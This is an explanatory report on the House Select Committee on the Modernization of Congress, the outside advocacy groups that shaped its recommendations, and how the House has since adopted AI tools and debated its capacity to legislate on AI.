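# Outside Advocates, the House Modernization Committee and Congress's Capacity on AI

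## What was the House Modernization Committee, and which outside groups worked with it?

The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress was a temporary committee of the US House of Representatives that studied how the House works and proposed ways to improve it. It sat from 2019 to January 2023, had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and passed 202 recommendations on matters including staff benefits, seating at hearings and office software. It could not enact them itself. Think tanks, advocacy groups and academics supplied it with ideas and witnesses, and many of them campaigned for it to continue. Several of the same people now press Congress on how its offices should use artificial intelligence (AI) and whether it employs enough people who understand AI well enough to write laws about it.

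### Origin and powers

Congress sets up a committee to reform itself every 20 or 30 years. The push for this one began in early 2015, when a group of former congressional staff from both parties started meeting because they thought Congress was losing its ability to use its constitutional powers, according to the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Final Report* (2022). They wanted a joint committee of the House and Senate because they believed members would accept reform more readily from colleagues than from outsiders. Four years later, the House set up a committee without the Senate. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, credits the committee's creation to the 2018 election, which brought in more than 100 new members.

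The House created the Select Committee in January 2019, in the same resolution that set its rules for the new Congress. The committee's mandate included the House calendar, staff recruitment and pay, administrative efficiency, and "technology and innovation". It could investigate, hold hearings and make recommendations, but it could not send legislation to the floor. The committee had six members from each party, and each recommendation needed a two-thirds vote, which meant eight votes, including at least two from each party.

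Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, chaired the committee throughout. Tom Graves of Georgia and then William Timmons of South Carolina, both Republicans, served as vice chair. House committees normally give the majority party about two-thirds of the staff and budget, but on this one, the parties shared a single staff and budget. Democrats and Republicans sat in alternating seats and later moved from the raised dais to a round table, where they could question witnesses without strict five-minute turns.

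The House at first gave the committee one year. In November 2019 it voted to extend the work to the end of that two-year Congress, after reform groups and members wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi in support, and in December 2020 the committee won two more years. The extra time mattered because other House bodies had to carry out the committee's proposals. Committee members introduced their own legislation, and in March 2020 the House passed a resolution advancing nearly 30 recommendations. They also asked appropriators for money and lobbied the House officers who run day-to-day services. At the committee's final hearing in 2022, Catherine Szpindor, then the House's chief administrative officer, said her office had sometimes failed in the past because it lacked such contact with members, according to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress.

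At the same hearing, Diane Hill of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on government management, suggested a permanent modernization subcommittee as one way to continue the Select Committee's work. Rodney Davis, the senior Republican on the Committee on House Administration and a member of the Select Committee, backed the idea. The Select Committee then formally recommended it, and the Committee on House Administration created the Modernization Subcommittee at the start of 2023, under a new Republican majority.

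The successor kept the even split, with two members from each party, and it can write legislation. Two of its bills passed the full House in its first two years, according to the House Administration Subcommittee on Modernization's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024). The subcommittee also recommends projects for the Modernization Initiatives Account, which funds improvements to the House. Congress had raised the account's funding from $2 million a year to $10 million by 2023.

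The effort then lost some visibility. Kilmer retired, Congress cut the account in March 2025, and by that July the subcommittee had held no public hearing in the new Congress, according to Roll Call's *They wanted to 'fix Congress.' They still do, modernizers say* (2025). Its chair, Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, said the work had shifted to implementation behind the scenes. The panel had also added "Innovation" to its name, partly because of AI, since the Select Committee had closed only weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Public hearings later resumed, and in August 2026 the subcommittee was asking congressional insiders and outside groups for new ideas, according to Roll Call's *'A forever project'* (2026).

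### The House bodies and support agencies

The Committee on House Administration, a permanent committee, oversees the House's internal operations. It sets the House's rules for using AI and regulates matters such as whether committees may pay interns. Staff of the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) manage the House's technology and procurement, and run the cybersecurity reviews that a new tool must pass before offices can use it.

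The other two serve both chambers. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes policy analysis and bill summaries for members and their staff. It is part of the Library of Congress and is funded through the Library's part of the budget, according to CRS's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor, and since 2019 it has had a dedicated team to assess science and technology. GAO also lent staff to the Select Committee to track what became of the committee's recommendations.

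### The outside groups

The groups around the Select Committee called themselves the Fix Congress Cohort. The network was informal, so counts of its size varied. Roll Call put it at about four dozen groups in 2022, while the committee counted more than 30 individuals and organizations. "It's not a coalition because we don't all agree on things," Marci Harris, a member, said in *Congress as First Branch, Once Again*, a FEDtalk podcast interview. The groups shared information and agreed on who would speak to the committee about each subject, so that it did not have to hear from all of them.

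Demand Progress described itself to the House in 2019 as a progressive grassroots organization with 2.5 million members, in a biography of its policy director, Daniel Schuman (U.S. House of Representatives, *Daniel Schuman*, 2019). Schuman had earlier been a legislative attorney at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and policy counsel at the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group. While at Demand Progress, he created the *First Branch Forecast*, a weekly newsletter about Congress, and built EveryCRSReport, a website that publishes CRS reports.

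Schuman and his team left for POPVOX Foundation in 2023, then moved in 2024 to the American Governance Institute, where he is executive director. He welcomed readers to "our new home" there in a back issue from the week of July 8, 2024, which appears on the page of First Branch Forecast's *It's almost recess, but first Chevron, IGs, and committee video* (2024).

POPVOX is the name of both a company and a nonprofit. Harris worked for Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee while Congress was writing the Affordable Care Act, and saw constituent email surge. In Roll Call's *Does your Congress need fixing?* (2024), she recalled keeping a list of things to fix and finding no office to take it to. In 2010 she left to start POPVOX.com with several co-founders, as a company that helps the public engage with Congress. The nonprofit POPVOX Foundation began in 2021 as a home for the advising,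 training and publishing that had developed alongside the business. Harris focuses much of her attention on what she calls the pacing problem, the gap that grows when technology changes faster than the institutions that must use or govern it.

Aubrey Wilson, who joined the Foundation in 2023 from the staff of the Committee on House Administration, handles most of its work on AI. At the committee, she was director of oversight and modernization under Davis, then deputy staff director under Chairman Bryan Steil (Wilson 2026, *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

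Lincoln Network, a center-right group now called the Foundation for American Innovation, ran seminars on technology and congressional oversight with Demand Progress and the Project on Government Oversight. Zach Graves led Lincoln Network's policy work in those years. Dan Lips, a former Senate aide who later headed policy there, wants a stronger Congress partly so that it can shrink the executive branch, which is not Demand Progress's reason for wanting one.

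Kevin Kosar worked on congressional reform at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. By April 2023, when he testified to the Modernization Subcommittee about the future of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), he had moved to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The Bipartisan Policy Center, which develops proposals with both parties, employs J.D. Rackey, a political scientist and former Select Committee staffer. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices as fellows.

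Much of the record of this collaboration comes from its participants. Harris said the groups were in many cases the only ones writing about the committee. The committee, which the cohort had helped to create and renew, called the cohort "an invaluable resource" in a report.

### How the groups exert influence

Harris describes a life cycle for ideas in Congress. Someone writes a long report, and it sits on a shelf for two years until a staffer goes looking for it in an emergency, finds the author and asks for a one-page version. Much of the groups' work is being easy to find at that moment, and the newsletter helps with this. The American Governance Institute writes on its *About Us* page, "We shape the information ecosystem of congressional stakeholders."

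Training helps too. Wilson teaches congressional staff to use AI. The American Governance Institute, R Street and Demand Progress offered a cybersecurity class for staff in members' home districts in July 2024. POPVOX has run orientation programs for interns.

Some groups also campaign openly. Gray announced in *Sign-on letters* that Issue One, a political reform group, and 14 other organizations had urged members to support the March 2020 resolution. Not every member of the cohort joined such efforts, since some nonprofits may not lobby.

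The groups can make requests each year when Congress writes the bill that funds its own operations. In April 2025 the House subcommittee in charge of that bill held its first public witness day since 2020, after a coalition of groups asked for its return. The members present asked no questions, according to Roll Call's *Outside groups call on Congress to buck the trend* (2025). Rackey asked them to restore the Modernization Initiatives Account to $10 million. The bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved that June included only $4 million, and in March 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center and its advocacy arm, BPC Action (2026), asked for $10 million again.

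Their requests for fiscal 2027 were often small and specific. The American Governance Institute (2026) proposed, among other things, a shared jobs portal and a map of the data that the legislative branch holds. Wilson asked for $500,000 to speed up the CAO's reviews of new technology and $1 million for C-TECH, a new House office for AI training and support.

Familiarity probably matters more than any single hearing. Wilson was a main point of contact between House Administration Republicans and the Select Committee before she began testifying as an outside witness. According to a U.S. House of Representatives biography (2026), Danielle Stewart handled the Select Committee's communications in its first two years while working for Graves, its vice chair, and now advises POPVOX Foundation. Rackey (2026), in *Written Testimony of John D. Rackey, Ph.D*, reminded appropriators that he had worked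 on the committee's staff. These people know which office can make a given change and whom to call there. Few newcomers with a different view of what Congress needs would have the same access.

### Money and conflicts of interest

The Hewlett Foundation, a large private philanthropy, gave POPVOX Foundation $300,000 in April 2021, the year it was founded. The two-year grant paid for a project to help Congress and the executive branch interact with the public and keep pace with technology, according to Hewlett's *POPVOX Foundation* grant page. Hewlett later added general operating support and $10,000 for an event on technology in government in 2023.

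The funding of the other advocates is harder to trace. The American Governance Institute is a project of the Fund for Constitutional Government. According to another biography, U.S. House of Representatives' *Daniel Schuman* (2022), Demand Progress was a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund in 2022, and its education fund was a project of the New Venture Fund. All three funds act as fiscal sponsors, which take in money for a project and handle its legal and financial administration, so the sponsor's name does not show who gave the money.

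An AI company would have an obvious stake in a group's advice if it paid for the group's staff training or sold the tools the group recommended. Wilson testified in March 2026 that congressional staff trust POPVOX Foundation because of its "philanthropically funded, vendor-neutral position." The Hewlett grants fit that description. Still, a group that takes no vendor's money can hold views that help some vendors more than others. Wilson also urged appropriators not to fund custom AI models through multi-year contracts, because the commercial market moves faster. She may well be right, but the advice would still favor companies with ready-made products.

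Harris says that POPVOX, the company, and the POPVOX Foundation share a mission. The Select Committee recommended that the House make it easier for technology vendors to win approval. If the company sold services to House offices, it could benefit from such reforms.

New House offices can also create jobs for the kind of people who propose them. C-TECH could do this, but it would also take over training that POPVOX Foundation now provides, so the foundation has incentives both for and against it.

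### Using AI and legislating on AI

Matt Lira, a former aide to the House Republican leadership and the first Trump White House, discussed Congress's digital competence in the Statecraft interview *How to Modernize Congress*. He distinguished how well Congress uses technology in its own operations from how well it handles technology in policymaking. The same distinction applies to AI, but discussions of Congress's "AI capacity" often blur it.

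Using AI in congressional work means handing some of an office's tasks to software. In Lira's simplified example, an office spends four of its ten weekly working hours sorting incoming messages. He estimates that automation tools already on the market could cut the sorting to less than half an hour. The office would gain time for research and oversight, but nobody in it would know more about AI.

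Legislating on AI takes knowledge of the technology and the industry. If a committee wants to require safety tests for the most capable models, its staff need to judge what such tests can detect, how a developer might pass them without making a model safer, and which companies the bill's definitions would cover. An AI model can help staff with the reading, but they still have to recognize when a company's witness is leaving something out.

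Different institutions supply the two kinds of capacity. The Committee on House Administration and the CAO decide which AI tools House staff may use. Expertise for lawmaking has to come from member and committee staff, CRS and GAO. The Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency, also provided it until Congress defunded the agency in 1995.

Advocates often argue for helping Congress use AI and helping it regulate AI at the same time. Wilson told appropriators that Congress is writing the laws that will govern AI and cannot do so "from a position of institutional dependency". The money she requested would pay for training in AI tools, trials of those tools at the support agencies, and faster software reviews. Her case assumes that using AI at work will also make people better at regulating it, which is plausible, but she offered no evidence.

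## What did the outside groups ask the committee for, and what came of it?

Most of the outside groups' requests to the Select Committee concerned the House's own technology and data. The committee turned several of these requests into recommendations, and House offices acted on some of them. It is harder to show that the groups caused the changes, because members and House staff were often already working on the same ideas.

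### The April 2019 letter

On April 5, 2019, three months after the House created the committee, 13 people, including Schuman, Zach Graves, Kosar and Harris, sent it a letter with nine options for better technology in Congress. The letter, R Street's *Options for Congressional Technology Modernization* (2019), noted that legislative branch staff had shrunk by 27% between 1989 and 2015 while messages from constituents soared. The signers wrote that this left lawmakers dependent on think tanks, advocates and the media for information. Several of the signers worked for think tanks and advocacy groups themselves. They wanted Congress to hire more people and make each staffer more productive with better tools. They chose options that the committee could pursue within 90 days.

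The signers wanted Congress to appoint a chief data officer to track the datasets that the legislative branch publishes, advise offices on publishing more, and help the public find them. They also proposed renaming the Bulk Data Task Force the Congressional Data Task Force and letting it look at how the whole legislative branch handles data, including information for oversight and replies to constituents. Congress had set up the task force to decide whether to publish the data behind its legislative website in machine-readable form, and the Government Publishing Office (GPO) then published the text, summary and status of bills that way. The task force kept holding quarterly public meetings, where congressional staff and outside groups worked on new tools together, but its formal remit still covered only bulk data about bills.

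A Congressional Digital Service would be an in-house team that finds and fixes technology problems across Congress. Two executive branch teams, 18F and the U.S. Digital Service, were the model. The signers asked only that the committee explore the idea and noted that Reps. Steny Hoyer and Kevin McCarthy, leaders of the two parties in the House, had already proposed it.

The signers also asked for clearer rules on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, reuse and improve. House rules did not make clear whether staff could report bugs to outside developers or ask them for features, whether offices could use outside code that had not gone through the normal review, or whether they could publish their own code. The signers thought a more open policy would save money because offices could reuse code and avoid depending on a single supplier.

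Finally, they drafted 15 performance measures that the House could track for up to a decade. These included how many days a vendor needs to win a contract and how many minutes a member of the public needs to find a bill. The measure that comes closest to capturing expertise in lawmaking was the change in how often committee reports cite scholarly and other expert sources. The other options ranged from security for members' personal accounts to better data on lobbyists, but the signers did not mention AI.

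### The pacing problem

Harris and the political scientists Claire Abernathy and Kevin Esterling gave the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress a way to describe Congress's problems with technology. *Modernize and Revitalize House Technology*, the technology chapter of the committee's 2020 report, credits them with the idea of the "pacing problem" and sets out its three parts. The external problem is that Congress cannot understand and respond to new technology in society, so its laws and oversight lag behind. The inter-branch problem is that executive agencies adopt technology faster than the Congress that is supposed to oversee them. The internal problem is that Congress makes poor use of technology in its daily work. For AI, the external problem concerns legislating on the technology, and the internal problem concerns Congress's own use of it.

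The committee blamed the structure of the House for much of the delay. Each member chooses technology for their own office, security matters a great deal, and a failed project wastes public money, so there are few incentives to take risks. The chapter contains 12 recommendations. Most of the changes the committee described there, such as better technical support for offices and easier access for vendors, dealt with the internal problem, but it also wanted to restore the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

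### Vendors and House technology

Harris (2019), in *Improving Constituent Engagement through Technology*, gave the committee an economic explanation for bad software. The 541 offices in Congress have little money to spend and find it costly to change suppliers, and the few vendors that serve them face little competition. Interns and junior staff suffer most from the bad software but rarely decide what to buy. She proposed yearly information sessions for new vendors and a satisfaction rating that vendors would have to maintain to stay approved.

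Harris also told the committee that she had found no office to take her list of fixes to. She could have built a system for House Democrats or for Senate Republicans, but no office handled digital infrastructure for both chambers and both parties, the way the Architect of the Capitol handles the buildings. Harris had a stake in the matter, since she ran POPVOX and described its new product for congressional offices in the same testimony. Still, her account of the market fits what the House did later. The committee's 2022 recommendation on vendor approval also called for more public information for vendors, and the Modernization Subcommittee held two private roundtables on the subject in 2024.

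Three years after Harris, the committee heard from Reynold Schweickhardt, a fellow at Lincoln Network who had spent 13 years at the Committee on House Administration and eight at GPO. In *Written Testimony of Reynold Schweickhardt* (2022), he argued that House technology projects were slow because there were too many at once and nobody ranked them. Every committee and office could give the CAO work, so technical staff moved back and forth between projects. Offices that grew tired of waiting built their own tools, which others could not easily use. The House also split technology development between the CAO and the Clerk, the officer who manages its legislative records. Schweickhardt said no other national parliament divided its lower chamber's technology work this way.

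One of his examples was a $50,000 prototype that put together committee documents automatically. GPO dropped the project in 2017, although preparing and publishing committee reports cost at least $4 million in 2017–18. Later in 2022, the committee recommended that GPO offer a standard process for automating the records of committee hearings.

Schweickhardt also explained that if outsiders write open-source code that only Congress needs, the House Ethics Committee may treat it as an improper gift. A large technology company could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on such code to win favor. But the gift rule can also stop a volunteer or a nonprofit from helping. The Select Committee recommended that the House allow the use of civic groups' software "where appropriate".

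The House accepted only part of this, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress*. The Ethics Committee had no objection to free code available to everyone, although the CAO's security staff wanted to review it first. The Ethics Committee firmly opposed giving outside groups access to House data and systems to build and test products, because the groups could later sell what they made. That ruled out the closer collaboration the 2019 signers had in mind.

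### House rules and a permanent successor

Some changes need new House rules, which the House adopts in a single vote at the start of each two-year Congress. In September 2020, four months before the next such vote, Demand Progress published 129 proposed rules changes and a shorter report with its top 13. With the committee due to close within months, Schuman called for "a permanent space for this work to continue" in Demand Progress' *Modernization Cmte Releases 40 New Recs to Strengthen the House* (2020).

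The question of what should succeed the committee came up again at its last hearing, in September 2022. Diane Hill, who coordinated the 45 organizations in the Fix Congress Cohort, suggested several options because the organizations had not agreed on one, according to the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Congressional Modernization* (2022). The options were a subcommittee, a commission under the Committee on House Administration, a renewed Select Committee, a task force of nonpartisan staff, and, in the long run, a joint committee with the Senate. Asked for her own first choice, Hill said she would renew the Select Committee and give it more power.

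Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University and another member of the cohort, thought a subcommittee would be a good place to carry out existing recommendations. For bigger changes, such as moving power from party leaders to ordinary members, he wanted a body with its own staff, money and procedures. Demand Progress preferred the subcommittee. In *What's Next?*, a recap written for the group's education fund, Swift endorsed one with equal numbers from each party, which is what the House created.

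Burgat's concern proved reasonable. SoRelle Gaynor, a former Select Committee staffer, told Roll Call in August 2026 that questions such as the number of congressional staff and how to reduce polarization "don't really have as much of a home now."

### From request to result

The table follows five requests. In some rows the committee recommended something looser or narrower than the advocates had asked for.

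| Request | Select Committee recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the Bulk Data Task Force and widen its role (2019 letter) | A permanent Congressional Data Task Force (2020) | The Committee on House Administration told the Clerk to rename it, and its role grew |
| Explore a Congressional Digital Service (2019 letter) | A task force to examine the need for one (2020) | The CAO started a House Digital Service in February 2022 |
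| Allow House technology contests with cash prizes (Schweickhardt, 2022) | Make events such as the Congressional Hackathon permanent and expand them (2022) | The hackathon takes place every year |
| Find a permanent home for modernization (Demand Progress, 2020) | A subcommittee of the Committee on House Administration (2022) | The subcommittee began work in 2023 |
| Set up an open process for ranking technology projects (Schweickhardt, 2022) | A high-level working group on digital infrastructure (2022) | The House never formed the group |

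The House Digital Service is smaller than the one the 2019 signers described. TechCongress ran a pilot of the original idea, and the CAO then built its own team. The team researched what offices needed and worked on tools such as a shared committee calendar, but Schweickhardt said it had to negotiate with other House bodies before it could take on some problems. It also belongs to the House alone, so it did not fill the gap Harris had found between the chambers.

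The recommendation for a working group is the clearest failure. The Committee on House Administration still closed it as "partially implemented", arguing that the House Digital Service, an AI working group, the hackathon and the Modernization Subcommittee did much of the same work. But none of these was set up to decide which of the CAO's many projects should come first, the problem Schweickhardt mainly complained about.

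### How much of this was the groups' doing?

If someone inside the House had an idea first, its adoption is weak evidence that the outside groups who requested it had influence. Hoyer and McCarthy had proposed the digital service before the 2019 letter. The signers also urged the committee to support software that shows how an amendment would change a bill. The Clerk released such a tool in October 2022, but the House was already building it in 2019, and Rep. Bill Posey had introduced a resolution for it in the previous Congress.

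At the September 2022 hearing, Davis reminded colleagues that they already knew he wanted a subcommittee. Zoe Lofgren, who chaired the Committee on House Administration, said at the hearing that some recommendations "were in the works" while the Select Committee was still considering them.

The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress also got ideas from many other places. It followed up on 283 suggestions and requests from members and staff in its last two years, and a session with staff led it to recommend Wi-Fi in district offices. The committee traced its recommendation for a working group partly to a trip that members took to the European and British parliaments in September 2022, though Schweickhardt's request for a way to rank projects looks like the source.

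The Data Task Force is the best evidence of outside influence. The signers suggested both the new name and the wider role, and the committee recommended the change 17 months later. But House staff and outside groups had been meeting for years, so the idea may have come from those conversations. The committee's use of the pacing problem is better documented, because it named Harris and her co-authors, but using their diagnosis is a smaller step than adopting a reform.

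The groups probably had the most effect on the details of proposals and on whether busy members kept paying attention to them. Some changes might have come later or been weaker without the groups, but probably few depended on them entirely.

### What "closed" means

The Select Committee had closed 43 of its 202 recommendations by November 2022. Kilmer and Timmons wrote in the final report that 65% had led to "implementation". That figure is correct only if it includes the 89 recommendations on which the House had made partial progress.

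The House Administration Subcommittee on Modernization, which took over the count, reported 113 closed recommendations by December 2024, of which the House had implemented 67. By August 2026, Roll Call reported, 152 were closed and 71 of those were fully implemented. The subcommittee had closed 39 more recommendations in about 20 months, but the number fully implemented rose by only four. More than half of the closed recommendations are not fully implemented, and another 50 remain open.

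The official figures are also a little unreliable. The Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) gives a total of 132, but its two components, 43 and 92, add up to 135.

The subcommittee can close a recommendation when the House has carried out part of it, another office is still working on it, something else has solved the problem, or the House has decided against it. The subcommittee rejected twice-monthly pay for staff after a study put the cost at $2 million to $4.8 million, not counting a new payroll system. It closed the recommendation for a mentorship program while the CAO was still expanding a pilot. The committee had wanted the House to give offices tools for surveying constituents about the service they receive, a proposal similar to one of the performance measures in the 2019 letter. The subcommittee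 called this recommendation "resolved" because members can buy such tools from vendors.

Some of these decisions are sensible. A reform body that never dropped an idea would be hard to take seriously, and Davis had warned in 2022 that "the low-hanging fruit is gone." But the number of closed recommendations is a poor measure of how much the House has changed. Even full implementation shows only that an office acted, not that the action helped. Kilmer said at the last hearing that the House often lacked the data to tell whether its changes had helped, and the signers' performance measures were meant to provide that data.

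### What the committee left on AI

The committee discussed AI in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, at a hearing on ambitious ideas for Congress. According to the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *What's the Big Idea?* (2022), Joe Mariani, a researcher at the consulting firm Deloitte, described two uses. Machine learning could find patterns in the results of existing programs, as researchers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had done to see which measures best reduced infant deaths. It could also simulate a policy before Congress adopted it, which Mariani said could help members "agree on what they disagree on." Researchers in Ireland had modeled how companies and investors might respond to different tax incentives and funding methods.

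Timmons asked whether AI could stop committees from scheduling meetings at the same time. Mariani thought it could help, but Timmons pointed out that committee chairs do not like being told when to meet. Kosar, who had come to talk about the complexity of House rules, suggested that AI could preserve what committees learn, since members and staff often leave within a few years. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, asked how to keep algorithms free of bias. Mariani said members would need to understand the limits of the models they used.

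Nearly all of this concerned AI as a tool for Congress, and little of it would have helped a committee draft a law on AI. None of the 105 recommendations the committee passed in 2021 and 2022 mentions AI. The recommendation most relevant to expertise was to make GAO's science and technology team permanent by law.

Some older recommendations later became relevant to AI. For example, the Modernization Committee had asked House committees to write bipartisan plans for using new technology. When the Committee on House Administration closed that recommendation as partially implemented, one of its reasons was that committees would have to write AI usage plans before they could receive licenses for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

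## How do these groups want Congress to use AI, and how far has the House gone along?

POPVOX Foundation and the American Governance Institute both want Congress to use more AI. POPVOX Foundation mainly asks for training, trials and faster approval of new tools, while the institute wants open data and a less guarded Congressional Research Service. The House has approved several commercial AI models, written a policy on their use and begun to help staff build their own tools, but it has provided little of the money the groups requested.

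### What the House has done since 2023

In early 2023, according to the Committee on House Administration's final AI report of that Congress, the public could learn almost nothing about how legislative offices used AI. The committee told the offices it oversees to disclose their uses of AI and to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework. It published monthly progress reports, partly to force discussion inside those offices. In June 2023 the House approved one AI tool for a trial and gave licenses to 200 staffers. It collected more than 200 examples of how they used it.

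The committee also found that vendors were adding AI to software that House offices already had. Staff could use AI without deciding to, so the committee began to treat software purchasing as the best place to track it.

In September 2024, the House issued an AI policy that lists permitted and prohibited uses and requires staff to protect House data. The policy allowed the House to approve some uses quickly, such as AI in assistive technology, and to ban others, such as deepfakes made without permission. The committee planned to review the policy at least once a year.

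In its January 2025 rules package for the new Congress, the House told the committee and House officers to "continue efforts to integrate artificial intelligence technologies" into its work, according to the passage Harris reproduced in *Next Steps on New AI Rules*. It told them to apply the AI policy's guardrails, look for administrative uses, and develop tools for drafting and comparing bills, but set no deadline or budget. POPVOX Foundation responded by asking for a looser AI policy, a working group with outside advisers, and money for training and for AI projects at the support agencies.

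By June 2026 House staff could use OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Wilson told Tews in *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026) that the Senate had approved all of these except Claude. Each member still sets the rules for their own office, and some have banned AI entirely. Copilot is the House-wide option, and the Modernization Subcommittee arranged licenses for thousands of staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rep. Stephanie Bice and the Modernization Subcommittee are rolling out AI*. House-run training began only in February 2026, and Microsoft delivers it.

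Some staff are building their own tools instead of waiting for official ones. Rep. Keith Self's office built a tool that summarizes newly introduced bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. An intern at the House Digital Service built one that transcribes and summarizes video. The intern said the tool counted the votes on amendments correctly in a recent test, according to First Branch Forecast's *Pipelines and Plans*.

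In July 2026 the Modernization Subcommittee started a program for such staff, the House AI Innovators Pipeline. Participants get a secure sandbox for building and testing software, and mentoring from technical experts at the House AI Center. The Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026) dates the center to 2024, but Wilson told appropriators in March 2026 that the CAO's AI Center of Excellence, apparently the same body, had operated without dedicated staff or funding.

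Bice also requested money for My Intelligent Assistant, or Mia, an AI agent that would connect to data sources across the House and help staff find information and complete tasks. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026) notes that appropriators must approve the request. Bice had already secured funding for PRISM, a new system for handling amendments and other work at the House Rules Committee.

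The pipeline is weak evidence of Wilson's influence. She recommended sandboxes to the subcommittee in December 2025, but the Committee on House Administration had listed one among its goals a year earlier.

### What POPVOX Foundation wants

The subcommittee had invited Wilson that December to describe how other countries use AI to deal with the public. *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration's Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation* (Wilson, 2025) describes two search assistants that help members of Estonia's parliament find laws and follow bills. The European Parliament has a public chatbot, built on Claude, that covers more than two million documents. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies asks the public to comment on draft laws and sometimes receives tens of thousands of comments. An AI tool groups them by argument so members can see the main points on each side.

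Wilson thought a chatbot on a member's website could direct someone who had lost a passport to the right caseworker and forms. Her examples show that other legislatures have built such tools, but they include little evidence of results. The only measured benefit she gave was an 80% cut in the time users of the European tool spend searching and analyzing documents, and that figure came from Anthropic, which sells the model behind the tool.

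Her requests to appropriators three months later were more practical. The largest was $1 million for the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH), an independent, nonpartisan House office. Six staff would start by offering training, office hours and practical guides to member offices and committees. They would contact offices instead of waiting for them to call. Wilson's model is the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which the House set up in 2019–20 to do a job that no existing office did.

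The case for C-TECH rests mostly on what Wilson has seen while training staff. They tell her they feel behind and do not know what the rules allow, and some have never opened ChatGPT. She told Tews that in large briefings staff are often uncomfortable asking what they really want to know, so POPVOX Foundation teaches one office at a time. An office that invites a trainer is more likely than most to feel it needs one, so her impressions may overstate the problem. Still, the House gave staff several AI models before it gave them much training, so many may well be confused.

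Wilson also asked for $650,000 so that eight bodies serving Congress could try AI tools for a year. The Congressional Budget Office would get $250,000 and CRS $100,000. The Joint Committee on Taxation, the Office of the House Legislative Counsel, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, the Architect of the Capitol, the House Sergeant at Arms and the Clerk would get $50,000 each. She left out GAO because it already has an innovation lab. Each body would compare at least two products before committing to a vendor, and the staff who do the substantive work, rather than the technical staff, would run the trials.

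The last $500,000 would pay for more security reviewers under the CAO and a new system that matches the length of a review to the risk. The House now puts every tool through the same process. Wilson wants a quick review for minor updates to approved products and for tools with a good record in similar governments. Tools that handle sensitive data about members or constituents would still get a full review. She also wants the CAO to publish its technical requirements and its procedure for submitting tools.

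Reviews often take more than a year, according to Wilson, and some applicants never get a formal answer. Her best example comes from her own organization, POPVOX Foundation, which built a chatbot for new staff and interns and submitted it through a congressional sponsor in February 2025. By that December the House had neither approved nor rejected it. Wilson said members had described similar delays, but she gave no figures on how many tools were waiting or how long a typical review took. Her claim that the delays make the House no safer is hard to judge without knowing what the reviewers find. Grading reviews by risk still makes sense, because a small change to an approved product should not have to wait behind a new tool that reads constituents' immigration files.

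### Schuman's data agenda

Schuman thinks AI will help Congress more if Congress first puts its data in order. In *Testimony of Daniel Schuman Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee*, he asked for one full-time post in the Clerk's office to support the Congressional Data Task Force, whose staff "wear too many hats." He called the task force the most significant modernization success he had seen in 25 years in Washington. He also wanted a catalog of current AI and other technology projects across Congress, because offices often do not know what others have already built.

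His longer list is the American Governance Institute's *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills*. House offices and outside groups had cataloged more than 120 datasets for a map of legislative data, and the institute wanted the finished map to be public. It wanted CRS to publish spending figures as spreadsheets, since people who study them now have to copy them out of PDFs. It also wanted the House and Senate to agree to build technology together. This had proved difficult with the shared staff directory, for which the House had supplied its data but the Senate's part had stalled over whether every senator's office had to consent.

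AI has made this agenda more urgent. On June 16, 2026, automated AI traffic began to crash Congress.gov, the Library of Congress's public website for legislation. The Library made visitors prove they were human, and 98% of the traffic disappeared, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*. Much of the automated traffic came from people building tools to explain Congress's work, so blocking it hinders their work. If AI models cannot get legislative information from Congress, they will rely on less accurate sources.

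Schuman's institute also wants CRS to work faster and share more. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* criticizes CRS for sometimes waiting for GPO to publish a bill before analyzing it, even when a committee has already posted the text. The Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, starts from whatever official copy it can find. CRS also has a sophisticated tool that finds bills with similar wording, but only CRS and House staff can use it. The newsletter proposes opening such tools to outsiders, with the confidence level of each match clearly shown.

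### The CRS bill-summary test

The most detailed evidence on AI in congressional work comes from CRS. Twelve analysts there write the bill summaries on Congress.gov and cannot keep up, so thousands of bills have a late summary or none. Congress encouraged CRS to try AI. In June 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that the agency had tested six products on about 1,000 bills. CRS employees reviewed the resulting 3,000 summaries and found only 3%, or about 90, good enough to publish.

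The test is weak evidence about the AI that Congress could use now, but several members took it as a warning about AI in general. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said policymakers should not have "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

FedScoop reported that the testing took place over two years. But according to First Branch Forecast, Donfried wrote in testimony that CRS did the testing in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, on products that had come out "over the last two years." The two accounts are hard to reconcile if those two years ran up to the hearing. If the written testimony is right, the results were at least 21 months old when Donfried presented them. CRS had also used the free versions of popular products, and today's models are far more capable than the free ones of 2024.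 Neither outlet names the six products, and Donfried said little about how CRS ran the test, such as what instructions it gave the models.

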